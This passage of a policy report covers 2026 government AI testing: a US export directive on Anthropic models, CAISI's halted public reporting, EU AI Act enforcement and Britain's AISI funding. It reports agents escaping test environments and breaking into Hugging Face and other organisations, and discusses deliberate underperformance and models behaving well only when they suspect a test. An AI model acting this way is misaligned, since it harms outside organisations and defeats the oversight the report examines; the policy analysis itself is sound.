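The legal basis was also in doubt. The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters requiring a licence for particular exports, such as chips bound for certain Chinese buyers. But according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they did not receive the code. An Anthropic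 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* objects that one-off private orders leave the industry and the public ignorant of the threat.

Other developers had just seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks, which gave them a strong reason to offer the government early access to their models. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government and, at officials' request, gave it to a small group of partners before its general release on 9 July. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release the same month. Neither company was legally required to do so.

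Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing power for their tests. These would ease some of CAISI's shortages but also make it more dependent on a company it has to judge. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would get a low score for added ability. The scale could prevent another dispute like this one, particularly if government testers did the scoring.

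### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework for voluntary access by the August deadline but did not release it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so many people outside government had expected to read it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official arguing that the government need not broadcast a document just because it is unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

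*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that government staff went through the text on 4 August with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to Fortune (2026), the companies at the meeting accepted the arrangement, while smaller laboratories remained uninformed. People briefed on the meetings described the contents to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026).

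| | Executive order | Framework, as Axios described it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
| Protection of the model | rules on security, secrecy and insider threats, to be agreed | high-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs |
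| Reviewers | NSA director decides which models qualify | officials from various agencies |
| Trusted partners | developer and government choose together | unclear who qualifies, or whether foreign governments can |

Vague definitions make it hard for a developer to know whether to prepare for a review. They also give officials more freedom to favour or burden a particular company. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech". The White House had still not released the framework when CBS News (2026) reported on it on 10 September.

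Leaving out open models is a serious gap, because a review before publication is the last chance to stop a dangerous one. Open models usually trail closed ones, so officials will often have seen similar abilities already. That gives them time to warn defenders, but no opportunity to ask an American developer to keep a dangerous model closed.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to final as possible. Testing a near-final version avoids the problem AISI had with Mythos Preview, which improved after the first test, but this testing comes too late to prevent harm during development.

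### CAISI stops reporting in public

In June, administration officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. The Wall Street Journal revealed the instruction on 9 June, the day Fable came out, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI kept testing models and sharing the results inside government.

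During the pause, NIST still released the joint British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and a draft guide to uplift studies. But the public could no longer read CAISI's findings on new American models, just as the government was deciding which of those models people could use. AISI's work remained more visible. Transformer noted in July that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately.

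In a letter of 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, to reverse the instruction so that CAISI could publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure models. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

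Fall resigned after a few months as director. The head of NIST has since run the centre as well, and the centre has lost other staff. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked the leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact based on "tremendous self-policing". His administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply. By October the centre had its new name, CAISSI, but its leadership was still temporary.

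On 8 November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The AP relied on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or play down findings that the AI industry dislikes. The article gives no example of this, but outsiders would have trouble noticing it without published results.

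### Secrecy and outside checks

Some of this work is better kept secret, because developers who know the test questions can train a model to answer them, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals repeat it. The NSA already has hacking specialists with security clearances and classified computers for them to work on, which CAISI would need almost two years to assemble. It also knows far more than a civilian agency about how foreign states attack American networks.

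These reasons apply to the tests more than to the results. AISI keeps dangerous details private but publishes results, as it did for Mythos Preview. The American government could release a similar summary for each model it reviews, with a description of the method and its limits. Outsiders could then question the conclusion without seeing the test.

The benchmark would still need checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch its mistakes. A threshold set too high would let dangerous models through without review, while one set too low would waste scarce staff on harmless models. The NSA may also want to use the models it assesses. In a memorandum issued three days after the order, the president told the security agencies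 to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and experienced staff, and don't depend on AI companies for money. They would assess the standards and the evidence, but government officials would make the final decision, much as they do when approving cloud services for federal use. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a bank or power company could see why it had or had not received a model early.

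This is a practical way to add expertise without revealing secrets. But it would make the process more independent of the industry than of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint the assessors, and the centres already work for the agencies they would be checking. The Federation considers the added delay manageable, but assessors who started only when a model arrived would use up part of the 30 days. They could avoid this by checking the benchmark in advance and auditing a sample of decisions later.

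Some people see an advantage in moving CAISI closer to the White House, which could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support the point about prominence, since people who could reach the president decided Fable's fate, and CAISI's test results did not change their minds. The danger is that a centre with a temporary head and no legal protection can't easily deliver unwelcome findings to the officials who control its future. Burns lost his job in four days, and the instruction to stop publishing came from the White House. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that weakened agencies and the influence of outside interests make the administration's oversight of AI hard to trust.

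The House bill H.R. 9363 would write the centre into law, making it harder for an administration to close the centre. It would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more authority. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy Department, which has classified facilities and no duty to promote commerce. Writing the centre into law or moving it could protect the testers, but neither would require the White House to consult them before blocking or allowing a model.

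## Legal powers in Europe and shared testing elsewhere (2025 to December 2026)

In June 2026 the American government forced a model off the market, although no law gave it the right to examine one first. The EU has such a law, the AI Act. It specifies which developers must test their models, what they must report, and when officials may run their own tests.

### Which models the law covers

The Act's strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 is roughly 1.02 × 10^25.

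A developer can work this out before training ends, without running any tests. The law firm WilmerHale (2025) explains that the developer then has at most two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the class, for example because of its test results or its reach in the EU market.

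Training compute is a crude measure of danger. Good elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as training it with five or more times the compute, so a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the threshold, could perform like one that reaches it. The power to designate smaller models could close this gap, but only if someone has tested them and noticed what they can do.

Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the dangers they must consider, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, hacking and loss of control. This list is much broader than America's Executive Order 14409, which covers only hacking.

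Most large developers show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed all of it, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has refused. Signatories promise to reassess a model's risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards if the risks are no longer acceptable.

### What the Commission can do

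These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not penalize violations until August 2026. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely in the meantime on warnings from a panel of independent scientists. It did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, two months before it could impose penalties.

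Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Officials still prefer to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which they discuss a developer's methods and suggest improvements. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes stronger measures for cases where these dialogues fail. The AI Office can demand information and access to a model, restrict sales of the model in the EU, or have it withdrawn.

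Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined just for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. The Office can therefore put pressure on an uncooperative developer before anyone has shown that its model is dangerous.

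The Office can also interview a company's staff, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. AISI has to rely on what developers choose to disclose and what its own tests reveal.

Parliament and the member states have meanwhile expanded the Office's duties. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 made it solely responsible for AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. For these systems, which would include ChatGPT, the Office must enforce rules on labelling chatbots and deepfakes as well as rules on extreme risks.

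### The AI Office's staff and outside help

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official as saying that the Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The safety team is about as large as all of CAISI could be on its present budget. But its members have to assess companies' paperwork and prepare legal cases as well as test models.

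The Commission will add more staff, but probably not until 2027. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described an expansion of 38 people as already under way, but Soares reported that the Commission had only proposed the posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis, in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, supports the later date, expecting about 40 positions to open during 2027.

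The EU AI Office has been slow to fill senior posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had attracted good researchers, including one from AISI, but had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's job closed in December 2024. The Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, about 19 months later, at the end of July 2026, two days before enforcement began.

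The Office buys much of its testing expertise. In May 2025 the Commission offered €9 million for technical help in six lots, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The subjects included weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. Nine months later, the research non-profit FAR.AI announced it would lead the weapons work. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes a three-year programme in which FAR.AI and its partners will model how an attack might happen, build tests for the most serious scenarios and assess leading models.

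If the six lots were equal and each ran for three years, each would get €500,000 a year, enough for fewer than two specialists at the cost per person that the Institute for Progress assumes for CAISI. A team that size could adapt existing tests, but it could not run many laboratory studies or keep replacing tests that become too easy for newer models.

The scientific panel adds 60 experts, including Yoshua Bengio. They serve for two years and keep their other jobs. They can raise the alerts that allow the Office to evaluate a model, and the Office can appoint them to carry out the evaluation themselves. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about recursive self-improvement and models escaping control, according to the European Commission's page on the panel.

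Experts in this field are so scarce that some have several roles. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, sits on the panel. SaferAI, one of FAR.AI's partners in the weapons contract, helped organise a public letter urging the Commission to use its new powers with resolve. Panel members publish declarations of interest, so outsiders can at least see the overlaps. The Office should still avoid asking people to review tests their own organisations built.

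### Access to American models

Most of the models that worry European officials come from American companies, which have sometimes been slow to share them. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the EU spent months seeking access. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic withheld Mythos. A Commission spokesman said that once the Office's powers began in August, it would secure access to Mythos if it needed it.

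Anthropic agreed in principle in June to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, five months after the April announcement, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Techzine reported in *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* that ENISA still lacked the newer version 5.1. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release.

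Five months is a long wait, because AISI estimated in February that the best models' time horizon for hacking doubles in slightly less time than that. AISI had already published its results on Mythos Preview in April, although it has no power to demand anything.

The new powers may have helped, since ENISA got Mythos 5 soon after they took effect. But Anthropic had agreed to share it two months before that, and OpenAI cooperated quickly without an order. American policy was a further obstacle, since no European order could have lifted the June ban on foreign nationals using Anthropic's newest models.

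### Agents that left their test environments

The Office's first serious case came days before its powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic then reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Google disclosed a similar incident in September, again involving three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

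The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July. In August it sent its first formal requests for information, to more than 30 AI companies in America, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission asked how developers secure their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release.

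OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report recounted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Among other things, officials wanted to know whether the agents had reached any organisation based in the EU.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Five months after OpenAI's disclosure, officials had asked questions but had not announced an evaluation, an order or a fine. Competition cases in Brussels often take years, so this was quick by the Commission's standards,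 but OpenAI had released at least two new generations of models in the meantime.

The inquiries also exposed a weakness in incident reporting. OpenAI's models had also left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the AI Act required. A regulator that depends on companies to report their own accidents needs another way to learn of them, which is a good argument for the whistleblower channel.

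### The dispute over research

The Commission's power to punish anyone for these incidents depends on two exemptions. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and Article 2(6) excludes models that exist solely for scientific research. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply because the agents escaped during testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts something on the market.

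The Commission holds that a developer's duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. The legal text gives this some support, because developers must notify the Commission when they know that a model will cross the compute threshold. This can happen long before release, so at least one duty applies to unfinished models.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) identifies four ways to read the Act's scope rules as covering models that a company uses only internally. It treats the exemption for scientific research as the most complicated obstacle to these readings. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because they have never released it.

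Article 2(8) does not protect testing "in real world conditions". An agent's attack on a real company may not fall under this exception, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and neither company intended its agent to leave.

The Commission has a stronger case where a developer was testing a model it had already released, since the exemption for work before release would not apply. Andrš points out that the case is hardest to make against models that have never left the company, and that OpenAI's technical report found an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that such incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Settling the question will take a Commission decision and probably a court's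 review of it.

If the companies win, European officials would have little authority over models still in development, the stage at which AISI warns that risks now emerge. Even on the broad reading, the Commission's strongest sanction, taking a model off the EU market, would not affect a model that was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also told Soares that a developer can say it has shut down the model and is using another. He suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem, which would address the cause of these accidents.

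### American state laws

Several American states also regulate frontier developers, but none has set up a body to test models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that fine would be 0.005% of revenue, while the EU can fine up to 3%.

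Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first state law to do so. The states can therefore act without recruiting scarce specialists or building secure facilities. But a state official who doubts a developer's published results has no laboratory to check them, and auditors will also face the shortage of testers. The audits will begin too late to help with the models of 2026 and 2027.

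### Other national bodies

Many other governments have set up bodies to study or test advanced AI. Most are research and advisory organisations with small budgets. The table gives early figures, and some of these bodies have probably grown since.

| Country | Body | Mandate | Staff or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute (February 2024) | testing guides and standards | about 30 staff (2025) |
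| South Korea | AI Safety Institute (November 2024) | evaluation and policy research | target of 30 staff (2025) |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute (May 2024), at a university | testing methods and research | S$50 million for its parent centre (2022) |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute (November 2024) | safety research | C$50 million over five years (2024) |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute (announced November 2025) | testing models and advising regulators | A$29.9 million (2025) |
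| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute (announced January 2025) | coordinating research at partner institutions | ₹205 million for the safety part of the national AI programme (2024) |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association (February 2025) | representing Chinese research bodies abroad | a network of existing institutions (2025) |
| Germany | Federal Office for Information Security | cybersecurity, including that of AI systems | more than 1,500 staff for all its work (2023) |

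Canada's budget is C$10 million a year, less than CAISI's $10 million. India's allocation totalled about $2.5 million. An institute of that size can study methods or test models in local languages but could not afford a full programme of cyber ranges, laboratory studies and uplift trials. Germany's figure is much larger only because it covers an entire national cybersecurity agency.

South Korea comes closest to the European approach. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers whose models used at least 10^26 operations in training, ten times the EU's threshold. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the law has been tested even less than Europe's.

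### What the joint tests found

Small institutes can save money by sharing tests. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. At its first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes presented a trial run on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They tested its general knowledge, its ability to work in several languages and its tendency to make things up when summarising a text. They wanted to see whether different institutes could get comparable results, and found that small differences in how they ran a test affected the scores.

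A second exercise tested two open models in ten languages. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. Human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the AI model that graded the answers, which matters because institutes use such graders to save staff time.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents in two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), so it had some practical experience a year before its legal powers began. The members were again more interested in testing methods than in ranking models.

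These exercises addressed the basic problem that one country can't rely on another's result without knowing how it was obtained. None of them assessed an unreleased model for extreme risks. The problem remains. Tech Policy Press argues that a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore could not easily reuse an evaluation report written for the AI Office, because governments have not agreed on testing standards. Researchers at RAND have proposed a European task force to write some, and its aims include reproducible results and reuse elsewhere.

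Dangerous findings are harder to share among ten governments than between two. A report on a successful attack may contain a developer's secrets and instructions a criminal could use, and each additional recipient could leak them. This favours bilateral arrangements, such as Britain's 2026 agreements with Germany and Australia, and its offer to test models for other countries. But the partners then depend on one institute's access and judgement. If AISI underestimated a model, they would all be wrongly reassured.

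### Legal power or technical staff

By December 2026, AISI had achieved more with technical staff and no legal powers than the AI Office had with legal powers and few technical staff. AISI had measured the hacking skills of successive models, found ways past their safeguards and told developers about the faults. The AI Office had used its powers to request information and plan investigations. The comparison is a little unfair, because AISI had been working for just over three years and the Office had been able to enforce the rules for only four months.

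Expertise also makes legal power more useful, because an official who doesn't understand how the tests work can't ask for the right version of a model or recognise an evasive answer. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, believes the Office already has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. The evidence so far mostly supports his view, except on the unsettled question of unreleased models.

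The argument for legal power is that some companies would rather not cooperate, and AISI's record covers only developers that agreed to let it in. OpenAI's unreported incident in May shows that even a company that often works with governments can fail to report something a regulator ought to know. A government that can afford only testers or a legal team at first is better off hiring testers, who are useful immediately and take longer to assemble. But it should obtain the legal right of access before it needs it, because the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on these models until two years after the Act took effect in August 2024.

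## Britain enlarges its institute (June to December 2026)

Britain hired its testers first and postponed legislation. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, AISI could test an unreleased model if the developer agreed, but it had no power to make developers hand over models or documents, or fix problems. Over the next five months, ministers gave the institute more money and a role in British diplomacy. Members of Parliament wanted ministers to give it a legal right of access as well.

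### The institute in the summer of 2026

AISI's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), mentioned Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer that ministers had announced two months earlier. A public supercomputer can run open-weight models, but closed models generally stay on their developers' servers, so AISI depended on the developers' goodwill for access to them.

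On 28 July, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. This was the first sign that agents in a cyber test were attacking real organisations. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI made it public a week later.

AISI also lost its full-time chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who had helped build its research teams. At the end of September she gave up, for personal reasons, both that job and her role advising the prime minister on AI. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would stay on as vice-chair.

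On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, that it had waited almost two months for a reply to its meeting request. The date AISI then offered fell in a parliamentary recess. AISI did give evidence on 13 October, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and representatives of four AI companies, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), published by the committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The slow reply was a small failing, but AISI does much of its work in private, and a hearing is one of the few occasions when outsiders can question its staff.

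### What the October money buys

On 24 October the chancellor, John Healey, announced several AI security programmes ahead of the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists their funding.

| Programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | testing new systems, research, technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | using AI against biological threats |
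| Other biosecurity work | £65 million | tracking dangerous pathogens, developing treatments |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents for cyber defence |
| Total | £415 million | |

Only the first line, 29% of the total, clearly pays for testing frontier models. The rest is mostly for defending the country against attacks and outbreaks, whether or not AI contributes to them.

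The Treasury's entry for AISI does not give the number of years the £120 million must last or the yearly budget it adds to, so the size of the increase is hard to judge. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that another item in the package, a new AI Economics Institute, will get £23 million over three years. If AISI's money also covers three years, it comes to £40 million (about $53 million) a year, more than five times CAISI's entire budget. At the $350,000 per employee that the Institute for Progress assumed for CAISI, that would pay for about 150 people, or about 115 if the money covers four years.

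Hiring 150 technical researchers will take AISI longer than finding the money did. At the pace of its first eight months, it would need more than four years, but it is much better known now and can probably recruit faster. Computing is less of a constraint, since testing five models thoroughly on ten cyber ranges would cost about 2% of one year's $53 million.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) later cited a larger figure, crediting the Budget with £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous Spending Review. It gives no breakdown. The £500 million probably includes October's money, because both cover testing and cyber defence, so adding it to October's £415 million would probably count the same money twice. If it includes all £415 million,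 £85 million remains for other work. If it includes everything except the biosecurity money, £250 million remains. Either way, AISI's £120 million would be less than a quarter of the £500 million.

### A biosecurity laboratory with company backing

The AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit, separate from AISI. Its first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). It could eventually help evaluators understand how AI changes biological risk, but AISI remains responsible for measuring how much a new model would help someone make a weapon.

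The government describes the lab as having up to £300 million behind it. Two-thirds of that would come from two AI companies:

- OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits (prepaid use of its models), along with access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme.
- Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in model credits, access to models and technical support.

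As EconoTimes points out, these are resources and services, not cash. The lab can't use them to pay a biologist or rent a building, so the government's £100 million has to cover such costs. A credit may also cost the company much less than its face value, particularly if it has spare computers.

The credits threaten independence less than they would if AISI took them, because the lab will use the models rather than evaluate them. But its scientists may soon know as well as anyone how much these models help with dangerous biology. A researcher who found that a donor's model made a virus easier to modify would be reporting on the company that supplies the lab's main tools. If AISI published a result that embarrassed a developer, the developer could also respond by cutting its support for the government's lab. The Cabinet Office's description does not tie the credits to AISI's findings.

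Ministers could reduce the danger by fixing the credits several years in advance, publishing the agreements and making sure the lab can switch to another supplier. It helps that Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, are also partners. The government has not yet named the lab's scientific advisory committee, some of whose members will come from industry.

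A similar dispute had already arisen over the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a senior role at Anthropic and intended to keep the ARIA post. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Onwurah asked how the government would stop valuable information about ARIA's projects from reaching Anthropic. AISI was not involved, but it deals with the same few companies and recruits from the same small group of people.

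### The letter of 29 November

Five weeks after the funding announcement, AISI's directors sent Burnham a four-page letter about the pace of AI development, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). It became public the next day, when Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. One of the MPs published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

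The directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process will go and whether AI could ever build a more capable successor without human involvement. They concluded, also with high uncertainty, that on the current course capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

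In the letter, the directors are firmer about the state of safety research. They find that today's techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

AISI can support this second point with its own tests of safeguards and of detectors for deliberate underperformance. It depends more on others for the first point, because AI companies hold most of the evidence about how much AI speeds up their research.

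Burnham and his office described the danger more strongly than the directors did in the passages he read out. He told the committee that AI building AI without people had come "a lot closer in recent months". Reuters attributes those words to the letter, but in Byrne's transcript Burnham says them himself after he finishes quoting. Burnham's office also warned of "a dangerous tipping point" in its statement.

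Burnham also told the committee that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of that rise could come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. An attack had forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline the week before, and the government suspected that the attackers had used AI tools. These attacks explain some of the urgency, but they involve criminals misusing AI, which is a different problem from AI escaping control.

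### Four guardrails and a deadline in Miami

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for 2027. Burnham wants the members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, based on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
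- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham told MPs that the experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". His office's written version of the third guardrail leaves this out. An embedded expert could read internal records and question staff as problems arose, which short visits before a release don't allow. The expert would need safeguards against becoming too close to the company, such as fixed terms and a separate employer.

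The government set up a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. It asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, which left the institute a month at most. AISI can probably write up its existing methods in that time, but a standard that other governments could use to check one another's results would take longer. Joint tests by the national institutes have already shown that comparable scores are hard to get.

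Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluations of their models. This could spread good methods quickly, but it also gives the existing staff two more groups to serve before AISI has had time to hire more people with the October funding.

None of the guardrails is yet a legal duty. The one bill in the announcement, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would make essential services and data centres report serious attacks within 24 hours. It is aimed at the organisations that suffer attacks rather than the companies that build the models, which are the focus of the second guardrail.

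International agreement will be difficult. In September Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, but he needs the American government's support for any rule that would bind most of the leading developers.

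### What it takes to judge misalignment

The third guardrail assumes that an outside expert can check a developer's claims. In the autumn, the non-profit METR tried to check a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight main claims, most of which need evidence from inside the company. The right-hand column below lists what a reviewer would need in order to check four of them.

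| Anthropic's claim | What a reviewer would need |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities | capability tests, and checks for deliberate underperformance |
| Severe misalignment across a model's whole behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice | records of how Anthropic trained the model |
| Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from models used inside the company | logs of internal use, and trials of the monitoring |
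| Anthropic has considered the right dangers | knowledge of which systems the models can reach |

A government evaluator with a good cyber range and an ordinary connection to the model could make progress only on the first row.

The second claim also shows why a reviewer has to examine the reasoning as well as the data. Anthropic supports it with four arguments, based on its earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the new models and tests of their behaviour. It rates severe misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each argument alone, but "very unlikely" based on all four together. The stronger rating depends on how independent the arguments are. Suppose a badly misaligned model had a 30% chance of going undetected under each argument. If those chances were independent, it would go undetected under all four less than 1% of the time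 (0.3^4 is 0.8%). If the arguments all failed for the same reason, such as the model always behaving well when it suspects a test, the figure could be as high as 30%.

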